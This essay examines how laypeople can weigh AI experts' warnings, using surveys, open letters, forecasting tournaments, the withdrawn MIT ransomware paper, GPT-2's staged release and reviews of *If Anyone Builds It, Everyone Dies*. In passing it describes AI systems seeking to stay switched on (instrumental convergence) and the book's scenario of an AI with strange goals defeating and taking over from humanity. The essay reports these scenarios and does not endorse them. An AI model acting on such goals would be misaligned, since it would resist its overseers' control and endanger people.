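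According to ScienceBlog's *Public may be more accepting of advocacy by climate scientists*, five of the six posts did not harm the credibility of Wilson or his colleagues, but a call to build more nuclear power plants did. So readers seem to have objected more to that policy, or to a climate scientist proposing it, than to advocacy itself. About 200 people read each post, so the experiment could have missed a small loss of credibility.

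By 2014, climate scientists had decades of measurements behind them, and most Americans had already made up their minds about climate change. AI researchers start at a disadvantage in how the public sees them. *Public Perceptions of AI Science and Scientists Relatively More Negative* used a national panel from 2023 to 2025 and found that Americans rated AI scientists lower than climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because they thought AI research was causing unintended consequences. That belief could lead people to distrust someone like Coxon because he is one of the builders, but it could also make his warning sound like something they already suspected.

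### Arguments and agreement among experts

Goldman's novice can start by judging how well each expert answers the other. Almost anyone can ask whether someone who warns about AI can state the best objection to the warning, and whether a sceptic can state the argument they reject.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts, of whom only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as staying switched on. The experts who worried least about catastrophe also knew least about such concepts. They may be less worried because they haven't encountered the arguments, or people who are already worried may be more likely to learn the terms. A survey taken at one moment can't distinguish between these explanations.

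Agreement among experts is easier to count but hard to interpret. In 2023, the group AI Impacts invited about 20,000 AI researchers to take a survey, and 2,778 did. Half of the respondents put the chance that AI would cause extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of human power, at 5% or more. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main association of AI researchers, says he declined to answer because many of the questions assumed the perspective of people who already feared catastrophe.

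If many sceptics declined for that reason, the survey overstates how worried the field is. In the extreme case, where everyone who didn't answer would have said less than 5%, the share answering 5% or more would fall from a half to about 7%. The truth is probably far from that extreme, since most people ignore surveys for more ordinary reasons. Whatever the non-respondents think, the survey shows that a substantial number of researchers take the danger seriously, which refutes the claim that only outsiders worry.

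The weight of an open letter depends partly on how independently its signers reached their views. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the technology behind current AI, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. If a signature is twice as likely when the danger is real as when it isn't, and a reader starts by giving the danger a 1% chance, one signature raises this to 2%. Ten fully independent signatures would raise it to 91%, far more than a list of names can justify. If the other nine people signed because they found the same essays persuasive, or because they admired the first signer, the figure might stay close to 2%.

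### Does building AI qualify someone to forecast it?

People who regard the eminent signatories as good evidence can point out that these signatories know the systems best. They have seen several generations of models exceed expectations and know how unreliable the methods of control are. Some also spoke against their own interests. Hinton, for example, left Google in 2023 and said he wanted to talk freely about the dangers. Critics would have found a list of obscure signatories easier to attack, so it seems unfair to dismiss this one because its signatories are eminent.

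The opposing view is that designing a neural network and predicting its effects on the world are different skills. Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio for the same line of work, yet he considers fears of extinction badly mistaken, so the award can't settle who is right. Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), which drew on forecasts by 284 specialists in politics and economics, found that the better-known ones tended to be less accurate. One likely reason is that broadcasters like confident people with a simple story, much as Price and Stone's students did.

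People care whether an expert's knowledge is relevant. *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief* (van Antwerpen, Green and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments, each with 105 or 110 participants, who read about an expert's scientific claim and someone who disputed it. Participants trusted the original expert more when the person disagreeing lacked expertise in the subject. Relevance is difficult to judge with AI because people disagree about which expertise applies.

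In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together specialists in various risks and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on ordinary political and economic questions. The median specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Months of discussion, with prizes for persuasive arguments, barely narrowed the gap.

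Nobody can score those answers yet, but some of the shorter-term questions have since been settled. One asked whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters gave this a 2.3% chance and specialists 8.6%, and it happened in July 2025. Both groups were badly wrong, but the specialists did better, having given it nearly four times the probability. So skill at general forecasting did not transfer well to predicting AI progress. Predicting a mathematics score is still very different from predicting whether companies and governments will keep control of the AI systems they build.

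It seems sensible to divide a warning into its steps and ask who is qualified to judge each one. An AI developer's opinion counts for a lot on whether current training methods reliably give a model the intended goals. It counts for less on how soon hospitals will trust an agent with drug doses, which Ana may know more about. A historian of nuclear weapons might judge better than either of them whether governments would react in time.

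### Interests and track records

The heads of AI companies have signed warnings that might also advertise their products. Less wealthy people who warn about AI have interests too. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over the past decade on non-profits and grants to urge elite institutions to take existential risk seriously. Campaigners have now turned to popular video makers. The group ControlAI sponsored an episode of the science programme SciShow that received 1.8 million views.

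A shared sponsor would make the presenters' agreement weaker evidence but wouldn't make the warning false, as with the critics whom OpenAI suspected of serving Musk. The companies on the other side also have far more to spend. A resignation like Coxon's is stronger evidence of sincerity, because people normally give something up when they leave a job, though sincere people can be wrong.

Goldman preferred track records to other cues, but track records on AI are sparse and mixed. In 2016 Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than they could within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals still train and employ radiologists, so the advice was poor. But Hinton had also worked on neural networks for decades while most of the field thought them a dead end, and he was right about them. Critics and admirers can therefore both find support in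 his record.

A more useful record would be a list of predictions with dates and probabilities. Ana could write that there is a 30% chance that a hospital will publicly report, by the end of 2028, a dosing agent's error that harmed more than ten patients. She should also state the conditions for the prediction to count, such as at least 100 hospitals using these agents. One such prediction would prove little, but from 20 of them a reader could learn something about her judgement that her credentials can't show.

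### A false figure with MIT's name on it

*Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, April 2025) claimed in its subtitle that 80% of ransomware attacks were "AI-driven". Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Two of the paper's four authors worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and two at Safe Security, a company that sells protection against such attacks.

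In September, Sivesind (2025) repeated the figure in *When Ransomware Meets AI*, on a security news site, as 80.83% of 2,800 incidents and assured readers that the statistic "isn't theoretical". The two decimal places may have helped the figure spread, since they suggest a careful count.

Researchers who track ransomware gangs then criticized the paper. Kevin Beaumont objected that it described almost every major group as using AI without giving evidence, and that it included Emotet, malware that had been defunct for years. It also cited US government reports as sources on AI, but he said they never mentioned it. Marcus Hutchins, another well-known researcher, mocked its methods. TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* reports that MIT's business school withdrew the paper. According to Techzine, the school also announced that it was preparing a revised version.

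Beaumont added that Siegel and other MIT academics sat on Safe Security's advisory board, and that the paper did not disclose this. Readers could still have noticed part of the conflict because the company's name was on the title page, but apparently few worried about it when it appeared beside MIT's.

The paper made a claim about 2023 and 2024, so anyone could have asked what evidence of AI use existed for each incident. Most readers could not have judged the answer, but they could have noticed that there was no list of such evidence. The critics had followed these particular gangs for years, which was a more useful credential than the authors' employer.

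The withdrawal doesn't mean that AI played no part in ransomware, then or later. But people who remember the 80% figure may now treat a sound one as more vendor marketing. In this way, a false alarm can harm people who had nothing to do with it.

### Has the field cried wolf?

When a laboratory calls a new model dangerous, sceptics usually cite GPT-2 first, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI initially published only a small version and held back the full one because people might use it to produce misleading news articles, impersonate others or automate spam. The press called the model too dangerous to release, and some researchers accused the company of seeking publicity. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far.

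OpenAI had not predicted a disaster, however. It described the staged release as an experiment and acknowledged that others could build a similar model. Two graduate students did so in August with about $50,000 worth of computing. The delay may have been unnecessary, or too easy to circumvent to achieve much, but these are criticisms of a precaution, not evidence of a failed prediction. Taking a precaution can be the right decision even if it proves unnecessary, as with buying fire insurance for a house that never burns.

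If delaying a release costs $1 million and has a 5% chance of preventing $100 million of harm, it prevents $5 million of harm on average, but it will still look pointless 19 times out of 20. The next table shows how much the absence of harm should count against a person who warned of danger. It assumes that the cases are independent and that a reader initially considers the person's estimate of the risk as likely to be right as a sceptic's estimate of 1%.

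| Chance of harm given in the warning | Belief in that figure after one case without harm | After ten cases without harm |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9% | Almost 0% |
| 50% | 34% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 48% | 28% |
| 5% | 49% | 40% |

A person who was 90% sure loses nearly all credibility the first time the predicted harm doesn't occur, while a person who said 5% loses almost none and should still be taken seriously after ten such cases. The table only works if the person gave a number, and many warnings about AI use words like "could" instead. Speakers who give no number can never be shown to be wrong, so they shouldn't claim credit later either. Floods of machine-written text did eventually arrive, including at the curl project, but they came from later models and don't prove that holding back GPT-2 was useful.

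Research on weather warnings suggests that false alarms do some harm. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) compared tornadoes across the United States and found that more people died where a larger share of earlier warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in that share was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths. In an experiment by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn (2015), people deciding whether to treat icy roads trusted the forecasts less when there were many false alarms. Slightly reducing the number of false alarms barely helped, but giving the probability of ice along with the advice led to better decisions.

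That last finding probably applies best to AI, and it fits the evidence that numbers reduce trust less than vague words do. The tornado result is harder to apply because one government agency issues those warnings, and residents learn within an hour whether it was right. Warnings about AI come from hundreds of people with different theories, and the outcomes take years. A listener who treats all these people as one source will trust Ana less because of Hinton's mistake about radiologists, even though she never said anything about them.

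### How reviewers treated *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has studied the dangers of advanced AI since long before ChatGPT. They argue that developers cannot choose the goals of the AI systems they train, so a system much cleverer than people would probably pursue strange goals and could defeat anybody who got in the way. They want governments everywhere to stop the development of such systems. The book makes its case through parables and a fictional account of a takeover, with hardly any hedging.

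Some reviewers mostly judged how the book was written. Stephen Marche, in the *New York Times*, compared reading it to being stuck in a room with irritating students on their first mushroom trip. That is fair to tell someone deciding whether to buy the book, but it has no bearing on whether the conclusion is true. David Shariatmadari of the *Guardian*, by contrast, found the book clear and its conclusions hard to accept.

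Others criticized the reasoning. Clara Collier, in *Asterisk*, also disliked the writing, but she mainly objected that Yudkowsky and Soares barely defend their assumption that AI will leap suddenly to superhuman ability, which their argument needs. If progress is gradual, people can learn from the failures of weaker systems. They reply that the leap isn't essential. However slowly AI improves, some system will be the first that could win against humanity, and methods that worked on weaker systems may fail on it. The philosopher William MacAskill objected that the book slides from claiming that AI will have imperfect goals to claiming that those goals will be catastrophic. Whether that step is justified depends on how much damage a slightly wrong goal does in a very powerful system, which neither side can demonstrate.

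One way to tell these criticisms apart is to imagine the same argument in the flat prose of a technical report. Marche's complaint would no longer apply, but Collier's and MacAskill's still would, and they might be easier to see without the parables.

Trippenbach and colleagues expected the title to fail with the public because reminders of death make people defensive. The opposite seemed to happen at a Harvard event about the book in March 2026. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports results for 89 people who answered the same questions before and after a talk, a two-sided conversation and a question session. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%.

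These people had chosen to attend and were already worried, so their responses don't show how the title affects someone who sees it in a shop. Among those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs, while 20% of self-described experts lowered their estimates and none raised them. The newcomers may have been swayed by the speakers' confidence, as the confidence heuristic predicts. Or they may have heard a good argument for the first time, one the experts had taken into account years ago.

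A randomised experiment could separate these explanations. One group of newcomers would read a chapter of the book, and a second would read the same argument in sober prose. A third would read the chapter in its original style, but with a necessary step of the argument removed. If the third group ended up as worried as the first, the style probably accounts for much of the chapter's persuasive effect.
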